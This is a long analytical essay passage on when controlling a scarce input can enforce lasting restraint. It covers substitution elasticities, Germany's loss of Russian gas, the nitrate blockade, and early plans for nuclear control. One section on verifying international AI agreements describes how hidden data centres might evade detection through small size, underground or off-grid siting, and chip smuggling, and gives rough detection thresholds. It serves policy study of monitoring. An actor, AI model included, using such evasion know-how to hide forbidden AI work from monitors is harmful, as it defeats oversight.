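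The usual way to work out the effect of a shortage is the constant-elasticity production function, which Moll and colleagues also use. If output is 1 before the cut and the supply of all other inputs stays the same, output after the cut is

Y = [(1 − a) + a × e^((s − 1)/s)]^(s/(s − 1))

Here *a* is the input's share of total cost, *e* is the fraction of the input still available, and *s* is the elasticity of substitution. At *s* = 1 the formula involves division by zero, but its limit is *e* raised to the power *a*.

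If a control removes 90 per cent of an input that accounts for 5 per cent of costs, then *a* = 0.05 and *e* = 0.1. With *s* = 0.5, the inner exponent is −1, and 0.1 to the power −1 is 10, so the bracket comes to 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. The outer exponent is also −1, so output is 1/1.45, or 0.69, a fall of 31 per cent. Output falls by about 7 per cent at *s* = 2, 11 per cent at *s* = 1 and 86 per cent at *s* = 0.1, and by 90 per cent with a fixed recipe.

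The damage therefore depends far more on the elasticity than on the input's cost. At *s* = 0 the cost share makes no difference, because production stops without the input, whether it is cheap or expensive.

### The ceiling on what an evader can produce

These figures measure how much a cutoff hurts, which is what a coercer needs to know. Someone trying to enforce restraint must instead estimate how much a determined evader could produce if it spent without limit on everything except the scarce input. The evader will not keep its other inputs the same, and may hire more engineers, build more plants and accept enormous waste.

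Suppose the evader multiplies all its other inputs by *x*. The first term in the bracket becomes (1 − a) × x^((s − 1)/s). When *s* is below 1, the exponent is negative, so this term shrinks towards zero as *x* grows. Output then approaches a ceiling of *e* × a^(s/(s − 1)), which the evader cannot exceed however much it spends. When *s* is 1 or more, there is no ceiling as long as the evader has some of the scarce input.

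| Elasticity (s) | Fall in output after a 90% cut | Extra of every other input needed to regain the old output | Ceiling, as a share of the old output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 7% | None |
| 1 | 11% | 13% | None |
| 0.5 | 31% | 90% | 200% |
| 0.1 | 86% | Impossible | 14% |
| 0 | 90% | Impossible | 10% |

The row for 0.5 matters most because it shows that withholding an input can do great harm and still fail to restrain an evader. A 31 per cent loss of output would be a disaster for any economy, and a government facing it might well give in to a coercer. But an evader who cared enough could regain its old output by using 90 per cent more of every other input, and could approach twice that output by using still more. At 0.1, using more of the other inputs gains the evader almost nothing. With this cost share and this cut, the evader can regain its old output only if the elasticity is above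 about 0.43.

The ceiling is also proportional to *e*, so it rises with every leak, but smuggling is less dangerous when the elasticity *s* is low. At *s* = 0.1, the holder could let through about 7 per cent of the normal supply and still hold an evader to a tenth of its old output. At *s* = 0.5, it could let through only half of 1 per cent, and few customs services can keep leakage that low.

An input that accounts for a small share of costs makes a poor chokepoint by this test unless the elasticity is very close to zero, because an evader has many other inputs to replace it with. If the input in the example accounted for 1 per cent of costs instead of 5, the ceiling at *s* = 0.5 would rise from twice the old output to ten times.

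A low ceiling is enough only if it is below the amount that does the harm. If an arsenal used to grow by a hundred bombs a year, a ceiling of 14 per cent still allows fourteen a year, and in about seven years the evader could make as many as it used to make in one year.

The function also assumes that the elasticity stays the same however deep the cut, which is doubtful. People usually give up the easiest uses first, and the last tenth may go to uses with no known replacement. An elasticity estimated from small shortages could then make a deep cut look too easy to survive. A deep cut also gives people reason to try alternatives they wouldn't bother with in a mild shortage, though. The formula helps show which assumptions matter, but for any real input the ceiling has to come mainly from engineering.

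### Germany without Russian gas

The best recent test of these ideas began in February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. At the time, Germany bought about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia, had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship, and was considering whether to stop buying Russian gas. On 7 March 2022, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues forecast that losing Russian energy would cost Germany between 0.5 and 3 per cent of GDP in the first year. *What if?* (2024) preserves their forecast.

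Their simplest calculation used the function above and assumed that Germany would lose 30 per cent of its gas. They set the elasticity at 0.1, deliberately lower than most published estimates. With gas accounting for about 1 per cent of the economy, the calculated loss was 2.3 per cent of national spending. A more detailed model of supply chains in forty countries gave smaller losses, of 1 per cent or less. The forecasters rounded the top of their range up to 3 per cent to allow for effects they had left out.

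Many people thought this absurdly optimistic. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 per cent. The head of BASF, the chemical company, asked whether Germans knowingly wanted to destroy their entire economy, and Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models. Germany kept buying Russian gas, but Russia began cutting supplies in June and stopped deliveries through the main pipeline at the end of August.

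German GDP grew by almost 2 per cent in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated. Growth alone doesn't show what the cutoff cost, since the economy might otherwise have grown faster, so Bachmann and colleagues compared GDP with the spring 2022 forecast by Germany's leading economic institutes. Over the four quarters from July 2022, GDP was about 1.9 per cent below that forecast, and the gap reached 3 per cent after a year. They consider this an upper bound on the cutoff's effect, because other shocks may have contributed. But the institutes made their forecast after the invasion, so they may already have allowed for some of the damage from expensive energy. Either way, the outcome was much closer to the March forecast than to a loss of 12 per cent.

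Germany replaced most of its lost Russian gas with gas from other suppliers. Moll and colleagues estimate that between July 2022 and March 2023, the country lost Russian gas equal to 41 per cent of its usual consumption. Extra imports, mainly Norwegian and liquefied gas, replaced 33 percentage points of that. Germany also put additional gas into storage. Its consumption fell by about 20 per cent, with households using 17 per cent less and industry 26 per cent less. Mild weather explains only a small part of the saving.

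If industry had been following a fixed recipe, its output would also have fallen by about 26 per cent. Instead, production fell by close to 20 per cent in the industries that use the most energy and only slightly in the rest. BASF itself cut ammonia production, which takes a lot of gas, at its main German site. It in effect imported gas already turned into ammonia, by making more ammonia in its plants abroad, including in the United States, where gas was cheaper, and by buying some from other countries.

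Spending on gas is another measure of how hard it was to replace. In this model, a cut in supply raises an input's share of total spending only if the elasticity is below 1. Gas rose from about 1 per cent of German national spending to about 4 per cent at its peak, though the country was using a fifth less. In the formula, these figures imply an elasticity of about 0.14. The estimate is rough because the price also reflected bidding by the rest of Europe, but it suggests that gas was hard to replace. Germany suffered little economic harm because it had to replace only a small part of its gas.

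In a discussion published by Brookings (2023), the economist James Hamilton objected that the calculation assumes away falls in employment and factory use, which define a recession. After past oil shocks, Americans stopped buying cars that used a lot of fuel, and car workers lost their jobs. Moll and colleagues accept that leaving out such effects was probably the biggest gap in the original analysis. They also think the 1970s oil shocks were worse partly because oil's share of the economy was about twice that of gas.

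Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, adds that predictions of this kind assume governments leave price signals alone. Germany mostly did, because it gave households a payment based on 80 per cent of their past gas use, so someone who saved an extra unit of gas still saved its full market price. Holding the price down would have removed much of the reason to save. The elasticity therefore depends on institutions as well as chemistry. Soviet managers had quotas to protect, so they probably replaced inputs less readily than their engineers could have.

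The German case is strong evidence against exaggerated hopes for economic pressure, but weaker evidence about restraint, because the damage depends on the size of the cut and on whether other suppliers will sell. With a cost share of 1 per cent and an elasticity of substitution of 0.1, losing 20 per cent of the gas lowers output by only 0.7 per cent, but losing 90 per cent lowers it by 83 per cent. The second figure is not a forecast, but it shows how steeply losses rise as the cut grows. Germany never faced a cut that large because Norway and others were willing to sell it gas.

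The other reason is that Germany was trying to keep a whole economy going, and an economy can replace things that a single factory cannot. Moll and colleagues cite the economist Hendrik Houthakker, who showed in 1955 that an economy can have an elasticity of substitution of 1 even if every firm follows a fixed recipe, because firms that need little of the scarce input expand while those that need a lot shrink. Industry leaders who said they could not do without gas were often right about their own plants, but their claim did not hold for the country as a whole.

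Restraint usually targets a single activity. If a control closes a bomb factory and its workers start making bicycles, the economy has adapted well and the control has still succeeded. The relevant elasticity of substitution is therefore the one within the restricted activity, which is lower than the economy's as a whole, unless people can reach the same dangerous end by other means. So evidence that countries survive embargoes doesn't show that a particular activity would survive one.

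### Why replacement gets easier with time

In the short run, producers have to use the machines they already have. A glassmaker probably can't switch a furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight, but it can with enough time, and at least one German company did. A household can turn down the heating today, fill the gaps around its windows next month and replace the boiler with a heat pump some years later. Elasticities grow as people have longer to adjust, a rule economists call the Le Chatelier principle, after a similar idea in chemistry.

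Estimates over short periods are therefore low. Bachmann and colleagues cite a survey of published studies in which the average elasticity within the first year was 0.22 for energy as a whole, 0.18 for natural gas and only 0.02 for heating oil. The heating oil figure is so low mostly because people don't replace a boiler in the middle of winter, so on its own it doesn't show that heating oil would be an excellent chokepoint.

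New suppliers also take time to appear. After the Chinese embargo of 2010, other rare earth producers took two years to enter the market, though they had begun investing long before. Prices then fluctuated, and one of the new producers survived only because the Japanese government supported it with a long-term contract. Investors hesitate to fund a replacement when the original input may soon be cheap again.

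A control meant to last for generations removes customers' hesitation about replacing the input. In 2022 Bachmann and colleagues advised governments to commit to high fossil-fuel prices for several years, so that companies would start switching at once. Customers have the same incentive to switch when the holder of an input credibly promises never to sell it to them.

Knowledge of substitutes also accumulates, because people rarely forget a substitute once someone has found it. Each search therefore starts where the last one ended. In the earlier example, if research slowly raised the elasticity from 0.1 to 0.5, the ceiling would rise from 14 per cent of the old output to 200 per cent, without any smuggling or disloyal suppliers. Even an accurate estimate of today's elasticity is thus a poor guide to how well a control will work in fifty years.

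Some recipes don't loosen with time. A person needs about as much drinking water now as in Roman times, and no amount of investment has changed that. The inputs best suited to lasting restraint are those for which a law of nature, and not merely the present state of engineering, keeps the elasticity near zero. (How long an actor needs to put a known alternative into operation is a question of build-around time.)

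### How Germany replaced Chilean nitrate

Before the First World War, nitrate looked like an excellent chokepoint. Nearly all the world's natural nitrate came from the desert in northern Chile. Farmers used it as fertilizer, and arms makers turned it into nitric acid for explosives. Germany, the largest customer, bought roughly a third of Chile's exports. When war began in 1914, the British navy cut off Germany's supply. German planners had expected a short war, and their stocks would have lasted the army only some months.

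The way out was a new process for making ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, which the chemist Fritz Haber had demonstrated in the laboratory in 1909. BASF, where the engineer Carl Bosch led the work, opened the first factory at Oppau in September 1913, with a capacity of about 30 tonnes of ammonia a day. Chemists already knew how to turn ammonia into nitric acid, but nobody had yet done it on the scale the army required. BASF committed to doing so in the autumn of 1914, and by May 1915 Oppau was producing nitrate in quantity. A much larger ammonia works opened at Leuna in April 1917. Germany also obtained nitrogen compounds from coke ovens and from another process that used calcium carbide and needed more power.

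The blockade on nitrate weakened Germany but did not make the war impossible to continue. Germany fought for more than four years without Chilean nitrate. The army had first claim on the nitrate that replaced it, so farmers went short of fertiliser, harvests fell and many Germans went hungry.

Timing had a lot to do with this. The first factory had been open for less than a year when the war began. In 1904 the process did not exist, and a blockade that cut off nitrate might have stopped the German army within a year or so. An assessment that nitrate was a chokepoint would have been correct then but out of date within a decade. Explosives still needed nitrogen, but the new process took it from the air, which no navy could withhold and which is about four-fifths nitrogen.

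Marine Corps University has proposed some "iron laws" of blockade for further study. One is that adaptation and substitution will challenge any blockade, and another is that blockades push adversaries towards high-risk strategies. Germany's conduct in 1917 fits the second well. It launched an unrestricted submarine campaign to starve Britain before the United States could enter the war. Britain's wheat stocks fell sharply, but it survived by rationing food, ploughing up more land, importing tractors to make up for missing horses and sending merchant ships in convoys. Germany had used much the same combination of replacements against the British blockade.

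Chile suffered the longest-lasting effects. Before the war, it supplied more than half of the world's usable nitrogen, but by the mid-1930s its share was small. Factories that Germany had built to survive a blockade kept making ammonia in peacetime, and companies in other countries built their own.

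## Would a bypass be seen in time to stop it?

Even if Britain had learned on the first day that BASF planned to make nitrate, it would have had well under a year to stop a factory inside Germany. Knowing about a bypass is of little use to anyone who can't act before it is complete. A long building time doesn't protect a chokepoint on its own either, since a project that takes twenty years still succeeds if nobody notices it.

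Visibility and build-around time therefore restrain only in combination. The condition is:

detection time + response time < build-around time

A bypass can be stopped only if detection time and response time together fit within build-around time. Detection time runs from the start of the bypass until others know of it with enough confidence to act, and response time runs from then until they have stopped it. Build-around time is how long a determined actor needs, from the decision to bypass the control, before the restricted activity is possible. The International Atomic Energy Agency times its nuclear inspections on a similar principle. If a bypass takes five years and stopping one takes two, others must detect it in the first three. If stopping a bypass takes as long as completing it, no monitoring can detect it early enough.

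Daley (2026) applies this to agreements on AI in *Proving the Negative*. Monitors have "information, not a warning", he writes, if they discover a forbidden training run only after somebody has copied the finished model.

### The signs of a bypass

A bypass is hard to hide when it needs a big site, a lot of power, unusual equipment or many people. For data centres, the buildings in which companies train and run AI systems, these signs quickly become less visible as a project gets smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the signs at sites of several sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work.

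| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else such equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary packaged air conditioning | 43% of American commercial buildings |

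Heat is the clearest sign at the largest of these sites. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger buildings, so a row of towers beside such a small building would stand out in satellite images. A site a hundredth of that size fits into a 12-metre container and would not stand out.

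In one test of software that searches satellite images for data centres, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten take 10 megawatts as the rough limit of reliable detection, but note that the figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Their estimates also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. They think even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if it were deliberately hidden, though this would be difficult at the top of that range.

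A bypass's power use can also go unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which an analyst could look for in grid records. But a state can generate power off the grid, and they point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Lawful users also make a bypass harder to pick out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, the largest of which can use 500 megawatts, and their steady load looks much like that of a data centre.

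In some places, data centres of any size are hard to find. Scher and Thiergart note that methods for finding underground sites may not be able to tell a data centre from other underground construction. Baker and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that searchers would struggle to find data centres under water.

Purchases also leave traces. A data centre needs many specialised components besides its chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest using the suppliers' records to find hidden sites. But it is easier to identify owners from such records than to locate equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of data centres large enough to check from public sources accounted for only 15 per cent of the chips. After allowing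 for chips that further work could probably trace, Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million would remain unaccounted for.

Evidence of smuggling can arrive too late to stop it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting accounted for nearly 300,000 of these. On the median estimate, more than half of the smuggled computing power had left no public evidence by then. Even when there is an indictment, it usually comes after the goods have moved.

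Purchases are also weak evidence when the equipment has lawful uses. Daley borrows an example from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large and fixed in place and has one purpose, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector learns very little from finding one. Sometimes the cover story is implausible. For example, Baker and colleagues say it could be suspicious if a major AI company claimed to be spending a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. A national weather service could make the same claim without surprising anyone.

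People are the remaining source of evidence. If a field has a few hundred leading specialists and thirty of them change jobs and stop publishing, their colleagues will probably notice. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews, spies and whistleblowers, and think states could start using these methods in less than a year. A secret is much more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking in a given year, a project of 1,000 people has a 63 per cent chance of a leak that year, while a project of 50 has a 5 per cent chance. Watching people is also more intrusive than watching buildings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 ways of checking that nobody is doing forbidden AI research, includes privacy concerns among the drawbacks it uses to rank them.

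Combining weak methods of detection raises the chance of finding a project. Three independent methods that each have a 10 per cent chance of finding it in a given year have a 27 per cent chance together. But the methods are often not independent, because an evader who divides a project among small sites reduces the heat, power use and staff at each site all at once. Dividing a project takes more time and money, and some activities can't be divided at all. An evader can conceal an activity with a large minimum size only by disguising it as something lawful.

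### False alarms

Monitors could detect nearly every bypass by flagging everything unusual, but almost all their alarms would be false. Suppose there are 1,000 lawful sites and one secret one, and a test flags 90 per cent of secret sites and 2 per cent of lawful ones. It will probably flag the secret site, but also about 20 lawful ones, so each alarm has only about a 4 per cent chance of being right.

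Requiring a site to fail more tests makes the monitors more certain that it is the secret one, but it also lengthens detection time and lets more bypasses through. If a second independent test is as good as the first, a site that fails both has a 67 per cent chance of being the secret one, and a site that also fails a third has a 99 per cent chance. However, the secret site has only a 73 per cent chance of failing all three, and if each test takes six months to arrange, three tests take a year and a half.

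*Plan A* (2026), by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China jointly regulate AI. A reader's comment under it quotes the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's relevant computing without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". American officials might well have ambiguous evidence, and could argue about it for years.

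The Soviet Union and the United States had such an argument over nuclear tests. In early 1963, according to Daley, the Soviets were offering three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all tests, and the Americans wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, rather than findings from seismology. The inspections would also have created opportunities to spy. The two sides failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

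Both evaders and opponents of an agreement can exploit doubt about detection. Setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity weakens the seismic signal. Daley says the technique was real, but its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban chose assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty of evasion and the consequences of being caught.

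He also describes a feedback loop in which governments limit inspectors' access because they fear inspectors will learn their secrets. This leaves doubt, which domestic critics use to demand stricter checks, and those make governments more afraid of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily break the loop, because software that can find a forbidden training run in a set of records can also find other information in them.

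Weak evidence also slows the response. An embargo or a military strike usually needs the consent of several governments, each with its own standard of proof. The accused government will offer an innocent explanation, which takes time to check. After a few false alarms, officials become less willing to act on the next one.

Monitoring takes time to build, so a control that began tomorrow would be at its weakest in its first years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that small data centres will be able to train large models jointly and that less and less computing will be needed. It concludes that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious work. Satellites and spies can reveal the broad shape of another state's investments without its cooperation, but learning what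 its chips are doing takes its active help.

### What happens after detection

Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends when the violation is detected. They leave the response to further research, although it can take up much of the available time. The strategist Fred Iklé showed why the response matters in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), where he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain more than he would lose from the consequences.

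He considered four kinds of consequence of a violation: world opinion may turn against the violator, and the injured country may react politically, take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or go further.

Few of these responses enforce restraint. Condemnation rarely halts construction. Restoring the earlier balance may be enough under an arms treaty, because the injured country can build the weapons it had given up. But when the aim is for no one to carry out an activity, restoring the balance means a second country starts doing it. Only political or military measures that go beyond restoring the balance have much chance of stopping the bypass, and governments are most reluctant to take those.

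The response also depends on the kind of bypass. If an evader is diverting the controlled input, the holder can tighten supply within days, and the evader may not be able to finish. Once the evader has a substitute or a rival supply chain, the holder can no longer restrain it by cutting supply. Those trying to stop the evader then have to rely on trade sanctions, sabotage or force.

Daley recommends checks that run while the forbidden work is in progress, a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and graduated consequences, such as more inspections or the loss of market access. Agreeing on these in advance saves months of argument, but the parties still have to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

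### What the timing condition asks of lasting restraint

Suppose that a project to bypass a control takes five years, and that in each year others have a 30 per cent chance of detecting it if they haven't already. The chance that they detect it before completion is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. But if stopping the project takes two years, they must detect it within the first three. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent, so about one attempt in three would succeed.

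With one such attempt each decade, the chance that all ten in a century fail is 0.657¹⁰, or about 1.5 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is over 98 per cent. Other values give very different results.

| Build-around time | Response time | Yearly chance of detection | Chance of stopping one attempt | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 years | 30% | 66% | Over 98% |
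| 5 years | None | 30% | 83% | 84% |
| 5 years | 2 years | 60% | 94% | 48% |
| 10 years | 2 years | 30% | 94% | 45% |
| 15 years | 2 years | 30% | 99% | 9% |

Even an instant response leaves an 84 per cent chance of failure over the century, because too many five-year projects are never detected. A longer build-around time helps more, since each extra year gives others another chance to detect the project. To keep the risk over a century below about 10 per cent, others must stop roughly 99 attempts out of 100. That requires a build-around time of 15 years if the yearly chance of detection is 30 per cent, or a yearly chance of about 78 per cent if the project takes only five years. A control that stops 99 per cent of attempts would still have about a 62 per cent chance of failing within a thousand years.

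The model assumes that detection is equally likely in every year, but projects are often hardest to detect in their early stages, when there may be only a few engineers with drawings rather than a power plant. Suppose the yearly chance of detection is 5 per cent in the first three years and 56 per cent in the last two. The chance that others detect the project before completion is still 83 per cent, but the chance that they do so in the first three years falls from 66 per cent to 14 per cent. A monitoring agency could therefore find most secret projects but usually find them too late to be of much use for restraint.

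Assuming one attempt each decade may be too pessimistic, because good monitoring discourages people from trying. In the first row of the table, an evader who cares only about average gains would try unless the loss from failure were more than about half the gain from success. A loss that large can often be imposed when the prize is commercial, but perhaps not when a government thinks it can win a lasting military advantage or believes its survival is at stake.

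The example is also too optimistic in assuming that every response works if it has two years, and that attempts are independent. In reality, a method of concealment that has worked once will probably work again until somebody understands it.

### Why build-around time shrinks

In the example, the tenth attempt takes as long as the first. This is unlikely, because the control itself gives excluded buyers a reason to develop a replacement. Ansgar Baums argues in *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (Stimson Center, 2024) that American policy overlooks this effect. He complains that policymakers adopted the idea of a chokepoint without testing or clearly defining it, and that some writers use the term interchangeably with "leading position". Rivals can catch up with a leader, and he thinks denying them access makes them try harder.

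His main evidence is the Chinese chip industry before and after the American controls of October 2022. China had set up a national fund for the industry in 2014 with about 20 billion dollars and added 32 billion in 2019, but the early results were poor and much of the money went to corruption. On his account, the industry lacked customers more than money. Chinese technology companies wanted to compete abroad, so they bought better and cheaper parts from foreign suppliers. The controls took away that choice, and companies that had ignored local suppliers now had to buy from them and help them improve.

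Baums adds that managers in the industry rarely believe a technical lead can last, because an engineering problem usually has more than one solution. He reports that even executives at ASML, whose chipmaking machines may be the hardest technology to replace, think leadership is more short-lived than policymakers suppose. (China's attempt to build its own such machines is a test of this.) The Chinese company Huawei had already replaced chips from the American company Qualcomm in one of its phones. Baums expected many more replacements, and thought China would continue them even if the United States lifted the controls.

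Some of this evidence comes from companies that lose sales under the controls and so have reason to call them futile. And Chinese buyers still had not found a full replacement by the end of 2025. On Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips then made up about a third of China's AI computing, and few people would risk smuggling if they could buy equally good chips at home. But Baums concedes that the controls may bring a temporary advantage. He claims that they speed up their own obsolescence, and evidence from a few years of smuggling can't refute that.

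Separability matters in practice partly because the incentive to develop replacements is probably weaker when permitted users can keep buying from existing suppliers. A state can still fund a rival supply chain, but that supply chain will lack the demanding commercial customers who, according to Baums, helped Chinese suppliers improve.

Even a slow decline in build-around time matters over decades. Suppose it is 15 years when a control begins and falls by three months each year. After 40 years it is down to five years, and the chance of stopping an attempt has dropped from 99 per cent to 66 per cent. After 52 years it equals the two-year response time, and even immediate detection is too late to stop an attempt.

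Partial bypasses shorten the remaining work. An actor can train engineers, collect spare parts and build factories for lawful products long before it decides to break the control. If this preparation takes up four years of a five-year project, others have only the last year to recognise a violation, but they need two years to stop it. Failed attempts may also shorten the work, because people remember what they learned. If each failure cuts six months from a five-year project, the seventh attempt will take two years.

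Permitted activity can also shorten the time needed to start the restricted activity. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would let countries keep adding chips while monitors limited how they used them. It reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls such chips "dry tinder" because their owners could quickly turn them to prohibited work if the agreement broke down.

The amount of input needed may also fall, which makes a project both quicker and harder to see. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, computing that takes 10 megawatts today will take 1 megawatt in about five years, and a project that would now need a site with cooling towers could use one that passes for a hospital. An evader needs the newer chips to benefit from this, but better algorithms help even an evader with old chips.

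Automated research could shorten the time a bypass takes. Suppose a bypass requires six years of research and design followed by four years of construction. If AI systems made the research and design ten times faster, the total would fall from 10 years to 4.6. With a two-year response and a 30 per cent yearly chance of detection, the chance of stopping the project would fall from 94 per cent to about 60 per cent. Construction would still take four years, so an input is a safer chokepoint if the plant that makes it is big and slow to build than if it is protected by difficult know-how. AI may also help monitors find projects sooner, as Daley notes. But if the response is slow because governments can't agree, faster analysis will do little to speed it up.

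Denying computing to an evader slows such research, but less than proportionally. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that an actor with a tenth of the computing would take about six times as long to get through an "intelligence explosion", the period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Its 80 per cent range is 3.5 to 8 times. If each further tenfold cut had the same effect, an actor with 1 per cent of the computing would take 36 times as long, with a range of 12 to 64. The group attributes most of the uncertainty to not knowing how fast software is improving now.

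### When is a delay worth having?

One reply to Baums is to accept that controls weaken over time and plan for it. The blogger Scott Alexander takes this view of the AI Futures Project's proposal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He reports an estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But he expects chips and algorithms to improve until a dangerous system can be trained on the sort of hardware a university owns. Neither country could then be confident that the other was complying, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He adds that the agreement will probably collapse if it lasts fifty years without achieving anything.

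The plan would therefore have the two countries raise the permitted level of AI together until it roughly matched the best human experts, and then pause for about ten years. During the pause they would use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) similarly proposes postponing AI that far exceeds human ability until adequate safeguards exist, which it says could take decades.

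Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on how people use it. If safeguards can be ready in fifteen years and the control is likely to last twenty, the control will have served its purpose even if it then fails completely. If nobody is working on safeguards, the same twenty years only postpone the danger, and more countries may be able to carry out the restricted activity when the control ends. Baums's argument is therefore stronger against a government that wants to stay ahead indefinitely than against one that needs a fixed amount of time for a specific purpose.

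The long reflection is harder to defend in this way, because its advocates want thousands of years and can't say when the thinking will be finished. A control that lasted fifty years would still help them somewhat if people used the time to create treaties and institutions that could preserve restraint without the chokepoint.

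## Did control of fissile material restrain nuclear weapons?

Every known nuclear weapon contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or both, because these fissile materials can sustain the rapid chain reaction that a nuclear explosion requires. Uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin, and more than a dozen countries mine it. But less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the kind of atom a weapon needs. A state must either enrich the uranium, which means raising that proportion, or run it in a reactor until some of it turns into plutonium and then separate the plutonium from the used fuel, which is called reprocessing.

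Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) describe producing fissile material as the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. The chokepoint is therefore the processing plant rather than the mine, although the first people who tried to control fissile material also wanted to control the mines.

### A plan to own the dangerous plants

In January 1946 the State Department asked five consultants, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. In March they gave Dean Acheson's committee *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It began with what we call necessity. The consultants reasoned that protection would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from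 clay or iron, but it could come only from uranium, helped in some cases by thorium. They saw no reason to expect new science to change that.

The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report's claim that nuclear weapons require fissile material is still right eighty years later. The report wrongly predicted that nobody would release energy on a large scale from the lightest atoms in the foreseeable future, and the United States did so in 1952 with the hydrogen bomb. But a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off, so it needs fissile material too.

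Barnard and his fellow consultants considered a treaty that would ban atomic bombs and send inspectors to check compliance, and unanimously rejected it. Making fuel for power and making material for bombs are the same work for much of the way, so an inspector in a national plant would have to judge the owner's intentions. The consultants cited an estimate that a single large enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as the accounts. They doubted that able people would want such a dreary job. They also expected that suspicion of its neighbours would give each country a reason to start secret work of its own.

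The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run all enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine, operate small research reactors and, under supervision, run some power stations.

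International ownership would have made violations much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could open a uranium mine, anyone else's mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, and other countries could act without waiting to see where the ore went. In case the plan collapsed, the Authority would also spread its plants and stocks among countries so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

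Barnard and colleagues saw little hope in planning controls beyond "the next decade or two". The American enrichment plants were huge and used enormous amounts of power. They wrote that enrichment would probably always require such plants, but that "it is not a law of nature".

### Why the first plan failed

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded swift and certain penalties and said no great power should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect a violator.

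He had a practical reason. A country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a plant from the Authority might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared secretly. A violator with a veto could block the response. But Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately criticised the clause as "unrealistic".

The two sides also disagreed about whether control or disarmament should come first. Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an adequate control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). The American sequence would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own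 programme while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet sequence would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check that others were not building them.

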